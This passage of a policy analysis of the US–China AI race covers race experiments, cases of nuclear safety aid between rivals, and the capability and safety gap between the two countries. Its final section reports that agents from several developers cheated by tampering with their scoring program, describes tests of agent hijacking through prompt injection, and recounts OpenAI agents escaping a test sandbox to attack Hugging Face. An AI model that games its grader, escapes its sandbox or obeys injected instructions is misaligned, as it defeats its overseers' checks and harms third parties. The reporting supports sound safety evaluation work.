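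Domingos and Han also built a model in which more successful strategies spread through a population. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reconstruct it and report that, at its main setting, unsafe play jumps from 1.9% when the maximum risk is 90% to 98% when it is 60%. Making unsafe moves less dangerous would then raise the setback risk from about 2% to 59%, whereas among the real players that risk fell from 51% to 33%. To fit the players' choices, Domingos and Han had to assume that payoffs only weakly influence which strategies spread.

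The difference probably arises partly because the players weren't holding back to begin with. A loser keeps only the points from each round, perhaps 12, while a winner gets about 112 and a winner who suffers a setback gets nothing. Losing is therefore almost as bad as a setback, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.9. Models of races over time also suggest that when rivals are this bitter, making systems safer mostly just lowers the risk. The experiment doesn't show whether milder rivals, who might have been holding back, would start to gamble if systems were safer.

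The comparison between groups has other weaknesses. Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% of players in the 60% group. Each player also faced only one level of risk, so the experiment didn't test how people react when safety improves.

### Does falling behind make players reckless?

Domingos and Han did analyse position, but only in exploratory regressions that they had not planned in advance. Their fullest regression lets the effect of a lead depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up its coefficients gives the following changes in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step by which a player is ahead:

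| Previous round | Change in odds per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both played unsafe | +23% |

So being ahead goes with more caution only if the player's own last move was safe. The paper's title suggests a stronger result than these figures support. Even the first figure has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and this rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out each player's first move. In a simpler regression that assumes a lead has the same effect after every kind of round, players who are ahead play unsafe slightly more often, perhaps because unsafe moves put them ahead, though this result isn't significant.

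The rival's last move is a much better predictor. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice are more than twice as high if the rival has just played unsafe. Domingos and Han warn against reading this as cause and effect, since the whole history of the race shapes both players' choices. But if states behave similarly, and each side's recklessness does encourage the other's, a leader may have an extra reason to help its rival become visibly more careful.

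The experiment can't test whether players give up when they have no hope of winning. A player who is sure to lose faces no risk of a setback, so they do best by playing unsafe every round and collecting the extra 1.4 points. An unsafe move by a trailing player may therefore be a desperate attempt to catch up or a risk-free way to earn a little more. A trailing player can't catch up with a rival who plays unsafe every round, because even if they also play unsafe, both advance by 1.5 steps.

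The players' situation was very different from a government's. The prize was £2, each player decided alone, and both could see exactly who was ahead. Most importantly, one player's setback did not harm the other, so a player would have had no selfish reason to make the rival safer, even if the rules had allowed it.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move.

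Pham and colleagues studied rank in races among three to five copies of two small OpenAI models. In some races, the prompt also described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks.

| Model and prompt | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
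| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

The first row fits the idea that laggards gamble, but the second shows the opposite pattern in the same model. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal is a selection effect, because copies that play unsafe more often tend to end up in front. Selection could also explain the first row. They count every player tied for first place as a leader, so if everyone plays safe, everyone is a leader. A player can be last only if another player has already played unsafe, which makes last place more common in races where players were taking more risks anyway.

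It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Changing the executive described in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the results depend so heavily on the prompt, simulated players are a poor substitute for the missing evidence about governments.

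### Weightlifters and other professionals

Sport offers higher stakes and more experienced competitors. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has six attempts and announces the weight before each one. A heavier weight improves the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announcement directly measures how much risk the lifter is willing to take. Genakos and Pagliero compared each lifter's announcements within the same competition as the lifter's rank changed.

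Lifters took the least risk in first place and the most in sixth, where they announced at least 1.8 kg more than in first. Further down, the extra risk shrank, and below seventeenth place lifters took about as much risk as the leader. The race models predict this pattern. The effect is modest. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so moving from first to sixth lowers it by roughly 2 points.

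The distance between competitors is more useful than rank for understanding a race between two powers, because the laggard is always second. Lifters with a close rival above and nobody close below announced 1.2 kg more than those with close rivals both above and below. Lifters far from both neighbours announced about the same as those with close rivals on both sides. A lagging power in a two-power race also has nobody behind it, so these results suggest that it would gamble if the leader were within reach but not if the leader were far ahead. However, both results come from rare situations, which made up only 5% and 1% of observations respectively.

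The prizes also affected how much risk lifters took. Risk-taking increased most from first to second place and from third to fourth, where a lifter drops out of the medals. The side in second place in an AI race may likewise take more risk if it believes that second place is worth very little.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders performed worse under pressure. A lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to lift a given weight than the same lifter in first. Race models leave this out because a power's risk in them depends on what it chooses and what it knows. If pressure also caused mistakes in AI development, a narrow lead would be more dangerous than it is in the models. Lifting a bar is very different from checking an AI system, though, and a laboratory has more time to correct its errors.

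Other professionals seem to behave similarly. Genakos and Pagliero cite earlier research in which mutual funds with poor results halfway through the year took more risk in the second half, and losing football teams made riskier substitutions. But *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines professional teams that started from unequal positions and had clear incentives to win, and its data did not support the theoretical prediction that trailing teams would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose.

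Weightlifting is better evidence than the online game of how experienced people respond to being behind when the stakes for them are high. Coaches usually choose the weights, so the decisions come from advisers as well as the athletes under pressure. But a failed lift harms nobody else, and a lifter who fails can often try again. Weightlifting also has no equivalent of shared safety research, so we can learn from it when a laggard is likely to gamble, but not how the laggard would respond to help.

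### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises give players many more choices. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to advanced AI, there are usually four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers report that teams playing governments sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system.

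The race models leave out this third option, since their laggards can only deploy, wait or drop out. It also changes what shared safety research can achieve. Convincing evidence that the leader's system is safe might prevent an attack by a laggard that fears an accident in the leader's laboratories. But if the laggard fears the leader's victory, the same evidence may make matters worse by showing that the system is ready to use.

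According to Axios, the developers also found that companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. A power that shares a finding therefore can't take its rival's public commitments as proof that companies there have adopted it.

The research institute RAND ran an exercise six times in which participants advised the US president. In the first turn, they learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claimed to have built it already and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety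 were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The United States was, if anything, ahead in this scenario, so fear of falling behind can push both leaders and laggards to race. Participants also had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were believable. In the online game and in weightlifting, everyone could see the score, but a government may not know whether it is leading.

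The disagreement among participants suggests that a country has no single level of enmity. Advisers to the same president differed over how much being first was worth, and Predd and colleagues found that this judgement affected how seriously the advisers considered measures that might help American AI development but destabilise relations with China. Whether a government shares safety research could therefore depend on which advisers it listens to. The exercise's main findings include support for an understanding with China but no offer of safety research.

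Exercises like these can reveal options that a simple game would exclude, but they can't show how often states would choose those options, because players face no real consequences for starting a war and organisers decide much of what happens. In RAND's exercise, all the participants advised the American side, so we can't learn from it how Chinese officials would have responded to an offer.

### A safer option for one side

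None of these studies tests how both competitors behave when one is given a safer option, which would be the most direct test of who gains from shared safety research. Domingos and Han's game would need only a few changes to run this test. One player could start a step behind, and each could begin with 100 points that both would lose if either had a setback. Ignoring the small payments for each round, the winner would end with 200 points and the loser with 100, or both with nothing after a setback. That corresponds to an enmity of 0.5, and a larger starting sum would lower it.

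The experimenters could then lower the maximum risk from 60% to 10% for the laggard in some pairs, for the leader in others, and for both in the rest. This would show whether a laggard that had been playing safe starts to gamble, and whether the leader responds by becoming less careful. In another group, the leader could decide whether to share the improvement, which would test whether people share when sharing benefits them or hold back because the rival might gain more.

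## Cases in which a nuclear power helped a rival with safety

Governments have several times had to decide whether to help a rival make its nuclear weapons or reactors safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding argues that being willing to help isn't enough, because one side can explain some safety technologies in a few sentences, while others take long contact between the two sides' experts. His theory covers when help reaches a rival but not who gains from it, which other histories show only in part.

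The recipients already had nuclear weapons or reactors. These cases therefore differ from the Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled, in which countries received technology in exchange for staying out of the race.

| Recipient | What the donor offered | Distance between the sides | What the donor feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of coded locks for warheads | Small, since the US had only begun fitting them | A more usable arsenal, but few exposed secrets |
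| China, 1980s and 1990s | No locks, but later help with guarding nuclear material | Large: 1,054 American nuclear tests against about 45 | Espionage, and Chinese help to Pakistan and North Korea |
| Russia, 1990s | Secure transport, storage and accounting for warheads and material | Near-equals in weapons, but Russia was short of money | Exposed secrets, and money freed for new weapons |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Fences, sensors, training and other equipment | Very large | Seeming to approve of the programme |
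| Operators of Soviet-designed reactors, after 1986 | Upgrades, training and shared experience | Large in safety practice | Longer lives for dangerous reactors |

### Coded locks and the Soviet Union

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a warhead without a code held higher up the chain of command. The first American versions were electromechanical switches with a single four-digit code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. American officials soon talked about them openly, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would fit something similar. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech that December, but the United States did not hand over any locks, codes or drawings.

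It is hard to establish when the Soviet Union adopted such locks. Ding dates their adoption to the 1960s. According to Podvig (2025), early Soviet weapons relied on authorisation codes that officers compared with codes the General Staff had sent them in advance, and devices that physically blocked the weapon came "much later". That could mean the late 1960s or a decade after that. Even an early date would not prove that American openness was the cause, since Soviet leaders had good reasons of their own to want control over their officers.

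The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that all land-based and sea-based weapons in the Soviet long-range force had the locks, but not all American ones did. Soviet missiles also carried explosive charges for destroying a missile launched by mistake, while American missiles carried them only on test flights. So the country that started behind had some safeguards that the leader lacked, and the United States might have learned from the Soviet Union if safety knowledge had flowed both ways.

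The same report came a month after the failed coup of August 1991. The analyst Bruce Blair said three senior commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters, and he found it unsettling that so much had depended on them. A coded lock can stop a rogue unit or a thief, but it does much less against people who have seized the government and the codes with it.

### A refusal to China

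Ding's China case concerns the 1990s, but *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the first refusal came earlier. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and brought back a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. The legal argument was also weaker than it sounds, because the treaty's ban on helping others make weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and China counts as an established one.

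In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict procedures. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, the assurance that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at any single point won't produce a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such accidents rarer. The Los Alamos group thought Russia might by then have helped China with locks, but this was an informed guess, and Hecker offers no direct evidence for it. If the guess was right, the American refusal to help left China no less capable and gave Russia the contact that the United States had turned down.

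Hecker recommended cooperation on warhead safety later that year. The State Department confined the programme to preventing proliferation and guarding nuclear material, and most of Washington worried about espionage and Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Even this narrow programme ended in 1999, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that espionage had probably helped China, more by informing its own designs than by letting it copy American ones. The panel also advised weighing the safety value of scientific contacts before cutting them off, but Congress ignored it.

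China gained better protection for its nuclear material. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, China and the United States improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive sources with a total activity of 7 million curies. Hecker believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, which learned from the civilian institutes. But he also writes in the same account that the Americans aren't sure how much the military side adopted. He helped create the programme he is defending, so his more cautious statement is probably more reliable.

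The United States gained information about the Chinese weapons programme. Agnew took rock samples from the test site for Los Alamos to analyse, because the type of ground affects the seismic signal from an explosion. Three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 worked in or with intelligence. After 1999 Washington lost one of its few sources of information on the programme. When the two sides tried to resume in the mid-2000s, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", because fear of unequal gains had made it politically impossible to admit that the United States had gained at all. So the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange.

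Civilian cooperation lasted longer, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since disrupted official engagement, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

### Russian warheads in the 1990s

The Soviet collapse left nuclear weapons in four countries and unpaid guards at many storage sites. From 1991 the United States paid for protective containers, safer railway wagons, better storage and systems for tracking nuclear material, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia. The United States and Russia also agreed in 1994 to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

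Cooperation with Russia was much easier than with China. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, and Hecker describes the American and Russian laboratories as working together as peers. A side that already knows how to build advanced warheads gains little from seeing a rival's. Russia lacked money and, for some tasks, equipment. American critics feared that aid would let Moscow spend its own money on new weapons, and nobody can rule out that this happened to some extent. But Russia was shrinking its arsenal, and a lack of safer railway wagons wasn't stopping it from deploying more warheads. The same American programme also paid to dismantle missiles and submarines.

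This is probably the clearest case of a donor helping itself by helping a rival. A stolen Russian warhead could have ended up in an American city, so the United States shared much of Russia's gain in safety. No theft of a warhead has come to light, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the aid worked, because there might have been none without it.

However, a donor can't control what its partner does with other countries. Hecker's review of Russian sources suggests that the Russian weapons institutes have also worked with their Chinese counterparts since the early 1990s, mostly on science relevant to weapons. The United States was therefore helping to stabilise institutes that shared their expertise with another rival. There is no evidence that American money paid for this work, but a model with only two powers would not include this drawback.

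### Pakistan after 2001

Pakistan was more an awkward partner of the United States than a rival. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists would seize one of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes a secret American programme, reportedly worth $100 million, that provided fences, intrusion detectors, identification systems, night-vision goggles and helicopters. There were rumours from 2003 that it also included permissive action links, but later reporting suggested that Washington had decided against sharing them.

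The treaty was a more serious obstacle here than with China, because Pakistan isn't a nuclear-weapon state under its terms. In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, a study by American military officers, Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996) had already noted that safety help for a new nuclear country appears to run counter to the norms meant to contain proliferation. If a country gets assistance once it has the bomb, others may expect the same. This fear concerns third countries, so it would apply even if the help did not increase the recipient's military power.

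Pakistani officials reportedly suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons, and they were reluctant to reveal where the weapons were. The United States therefore mostly provided equipment that was not part of the warhead, such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, which have more general military uses than a lock does.

The effect of American security aid on the safety of Pakistan's nuclear weapons is largely secret. Pakistan's arsenal has grown from a few dozen warheads in 2001 to about 170, and it now includes short-range weapons that are harder to guard because the army would have to move them towards the front in a crisis. Rivalry with India explains this growth well enough without assuming that American aid, such as fencing, contributed to it.

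### Reactors after Chernobyl

Civilian reactors involve less secrecy than weapons, but politics could still interrupt cooperation. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, exchanges with Moscow on reactor safety stopped when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and resumed only after the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. In April 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, the two countries set up a joint committee to share safety information. After 1991, Western governments paid for upgrades and training across the former Soviet bloc.

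Soviet engineers made the most urgent changes to Chernobyl-type reactors themselves, adding material that absorbs neutrons and speeding up emergency shutdown. Western help supplemented this work, so it can't be the only reason there hasn't been another such accident. The donors had their own interest in preventing one, since fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of Europe.

The main fear about safety aid was that upgrades would keep reactors running that ought to close, and this partly came true. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted money to improve its four oldest reactors and agreed to close them by about the end of 1998 if it had enough other power. The last two ran until the end of 2006, the day before Bulgaria joined the European Union. Lithuania likewise closed its two Chernobyl-type reactors as a condition of membership. Membership mattered more to these governments than safety aid. Russia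 had no such incentive and kept several Chernobyl-type reactors running for decades.

A safety advance in reactor technology can also become a competitor's product. Westinghouse's AP1000 is a reactor with emergency cooling that works without pumps or outside power. China bought the design and the technology behind it, and is now building its own version, the CAP1000, beside the original reactors at Haiyang, as a photograph published with an article by Pan shows. Westinghouse was paid for its technology, but a developer that published an AI technique that improved both safety and competitiveness would not be.

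### Are safer weapons more usable?

The main strategic objection to helping a rival with nuclear safety is that a government will deploy more weapons, and keep them readier to fire, if it worries less about accidents and disobedient officers. This kind of risk compensation is quite plausible, because locks can partly replace precautions that slow a launch, such as the early Soviet practice of keeping warheads in storage or China's reliance on strict procedures. Kennedy's order covered weapons still "to be dispersed" to NATO commands as well as those already there, so the American locks accompanied further deployment.

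If a lock removes a fraction f of each deployed weapon's risk of unauthorised use, the total risk of such use falls unless the number of deployed weapons grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f). The recipient would have to deploy ten times as many weapons to cancel the benefit of a lock that removes 90% of the risk, or twice as many for one that removes half. This calculation covers only unauthorised use. Each additional weapon also adds to the danger of a deliberate attack, which a lock does not reduce.

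The usual reply is that the recipient would have deployed the weapons anyway. In the terms of the race models, that would mean safety wasn't a binding constraint, so the help reduced risk without adding power. For the Soviet Union, the reply depends on the disputed dates. Moscow was clearly willing to deploy without the locks if they came well after the missile build-up of the 1960s, but if they arrived during the build-up, we can't tell whether they encouraged it. The Soviet arsenal eventually reached 41,000 weapons, but Moscow's effort to catch up with an American stockpile that had peaked at 31,000 explains this much more simply than better locks do.

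China offers a rough comparison, since the United States refused to help it with safety. China's arsenal stayed small for decades and has since grown to perhaps 600 warheads, with missiles that Hecker describes as more flexible and ready. The American refusal didn't prevent this growth. It might have delayed it, but China's policy of keeping only a small deterrent is a more likely reason for the delay. Russia may also have helped China with locks, which makes the comparison even less clear.

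The reply seems stronger for the weapons cases, where rivalry drove deployment and governments accepted considerable risk. The objection is stronger for reactors, because public fear and foreign pressure threatened to close them and better safety gave their owners an argument for keeping them open.

### Why ideas travelled more easily than systems

The basic idea of a permissive action link is simply to put a switch in a warhead's arming circuit and keep the code for it somewhere else. Soviet engineers could build their own version for their own warheads without having to trust American hardware or be told how American warheads worked.

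Later locks were harder to share. Designers put them deep inside the weapon, so that a thief would have to take it apart to bypass them. To fit such a lock, an engineer needs to know the warhead in detail, so either the donor reveals its own design as an example or the recipient lets a rival examine its weapons. One-point safety is even harder to share, because checking it draws on much of the same physics as designing a warhead.

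China's last nuclear tests show how closely safety and performance can be linked. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week. According to a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, it demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads and later helped China put several warheads on one missile. A test in July 1996 demonstrated the less sensitive explosives. A rival that helped with such a programme could hardly have improved the weapons' safety without also improving their performance.

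Methods for guarding nuclear material were easier to share because they reveal little about warheads, but sharing them still took years of contact. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn these methods. Joint workshops began in 1996, and the first full demonstration in Beijing followed in 1998. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues replied that it wasn't a problem in China. They changed their minds only after several visits and workshops.

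The drawback of close contact is that it passes on knowledge beyond the agreed subject. Hecker thinks China was less interested in particular American secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked their computer codes. China's weapons laboratories later reorganised themselves along similar lines. Most of this learning probably came from students, academic visits and published work rather than the safety programme. Even so, the safety techniques that need the most contact are also the most likely to improve a laggard's research in general.

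RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests, from the example of the locks, that the United States may again want a safer competitor but might do better to discuss incident reporting and risk management than technical matters. This caution about technical matters seems too broad, since the idea of a coded lock was technical and the United States gave up almost nothing by sharing it. A more useful distinction is whether the recipient can apply a finding without seeing the donor's systems or working beside its researchers. A published method for detecting a hijacked AI agent may meet this condition, while joint work on the internals of each side's strongest model would not. RAND also points out that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, which is a reason to maintain some contact even when there is little to share yet.

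### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the technological gap between donor and recipient, the hostility between them, and the type of technology. Russia was the recipient closest to the donor's level, and it was also unusually friendly in the 1990s. Pakistan was far behind but wasn't competing with the United States. The donor was always the United States or its allies, so the cases offer little evidence of how a Chinese government would behave if it were ahead, or how an American government would respond to help from a rival.

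The outcomes are also hard to measure. No country is known to have had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, whether or not it received foreign help, so we can't compare accident rates. We have to rely on whether a recipient adopted a safeguard that experts consider effective. Governments keep much of that information secret, along with near misses and any military advantage the recipient gained.

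The biggest limit on the comparison with AI is that both rivals already had nuclear arsenals. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first, so a somewhat more usable Soviet force changed little for Washington. Locks also left a warhead's explosive power unchanged, whereas an AI safety technique can make the system itself more useful. An AI leader that expects a few months' advantage to be decisive would take a larger risk by sharing safety research than Kennedy's officials took when they publicly described a four-digit lock.

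## Measurements: how far apart the United States and China are, and whom safety holds back

The United States leads China in AI by roughly a few months, at least among released models. Researchers have measured that lead fairly well, but they know much less about how safe each side's systems are, which side is holding systems back for safety reasons, and whether Chinese developers would use the safety research they received.

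### The lead in months

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, gets similar results. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking skills. The six-month lag in Gan's simulation is therefore a reasonable assumption.

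Other estimates are percentages and sound much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

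A small percentage and a lag of several months can describe the same gap. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a lag of seven months equals about 8 points, or roughly 5% of GPT-5.2's score of about 152. But that percentage depends on where the index sets its zero, which is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap between the same models would be about 15%.

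The choice of tests also matters a great deal, as CAISI's own scores for GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Math Tournament 2025 | 97.8% | 98.7% | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
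| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |

The two models can't differ much on tests where both score near the maximum. PortBench is also the only one of the six tests that CAISI keeps private, so no developer can have trained on it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. An average that includes many easy or public tests will make China look closer to the United States than it is on the long, difficult tasks that matter most in a race.

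Even estimates in months depend on how analysts measure the lag. New models come out every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model's score seldom equals that of any earlier American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can count from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one, count from the one scoring just below it, or measure the gap between smooth lines fitted to each country's scores. Using a single neighbouring model overestimates or underestimates the lag, so scaling01 prefers the fitted lines.

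Jumps in the frontier also make the gap harder to measure. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights, several of them Chinese, have been on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. At the frontier's usual pace, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures are consistent if the frontier has been rising faster than usual, or in large steps.

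The gap seems to have widened in the autumn. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, 3 points below Claude Opus 5. In December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot's newest model had matched one American model within 93 days but was 11 to 12 points below the best. The two comparisons may use different versions of the index. Still, one good release on either side can change the gap noticeably, so the policy researcher Samm Sacks had reason to call it "narrow and fragile" in a September interview with Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

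Four to eight months is a fair range for China's lag in released models. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for unreleased ones. If American companies keep their best models in-house for longer, the published lag will shrink even if the real one doesn't.

### The lag if the leader slowed down

The race models also depend on catch-up time, which could be much longer than the lag if the laggard relies on copying. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this its main point. It divides Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

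They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and American companies could do something about it. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of its size. In Gan's simulation, copying of all kinds accounted for 81% of the laggard's initial progress, but he fitted that figure to forecasters' guesses. If the figure is about right, a leader that pauses to do safety research keeps most of its lead for quite a while. If Chinese companies could have built their recent models unaided, a leader that pauses would lose its six-month lead in about six months.

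### How safe the two sides' models are

GLM-5.2 had mixed results in CAISI's tests. It did well against agent hijacking through prompt injection. CAISI placed the best of 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When a program searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other models with downloadable weights but not as long as the American closed models.

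This is a large change from a year earlier. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. The two evaluations covered different companies and used different tests, so they don't measure a trend precisely.

GLM-5.2 did worse at refusing dangerous requests. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the 10 agent tasks CAISI gave it that involved building software attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than other Chinese models.

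The comparison is slightly unfair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters in place, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its service. However, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters too. They can also remove its trained refusals, so even where GLM-5.2 tested well, its safeguards would do little to stop a determined attacker.

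Moonshot's Kimi K3 had similar weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI examined it together in July 2026 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It was also less capable than the best American models, which provides some protection. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest American models, with their outer filters off, did so in 20 on average. According to TechInformed, the agencies could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is fairly uncertain.

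CAISI is not neutral, since the US government has told it to assess adversaries' AI systems, though its favourable findings about hijacking make its unfavourable ones easier to believe. Tests of this kind also call for caution because they don't separate the effects of nationality from those of the decision to release weights.

A December 2026 comparison by the security company Gray Swan helps separate the two. It measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Most of the results below come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The figures for Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

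| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google (US) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic (US) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google (US) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | American and Chinese | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (US) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google (US) | 62.8% |

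According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was one from the American company Nvidia. The two models with the highest rates are American and closed. The best and worst American models differ by about 60 percentage points, far more than any plausible difference between the two countries' averages. Saying that American AI is safer than Chinese AI therefore leaves out most of the differences Gray Swan measured.

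These rates are also rough, because Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rankings change with the type of danger. In tests of prompt injection, Google's newest models were among the most resistant, while attackers succeeded against Nvidia's in 94.3% of cases.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) examines what companies do rather than how their models behave. It covers five American and three Chinese developers and reports gaps in testing even at careful ones. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its models could help novices with biological weapons but not with chemical ones. In the institute's wider AI Safety Index that winter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored clearly higher than the rest, while xAI and Meta scored in the same range as the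 Chinese companies.

Good scores don't rule out serious accidents either. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese developers distribute their models' weights through it, so harm from the leader's systems can reach the laggard.

### Which side is holding systems back

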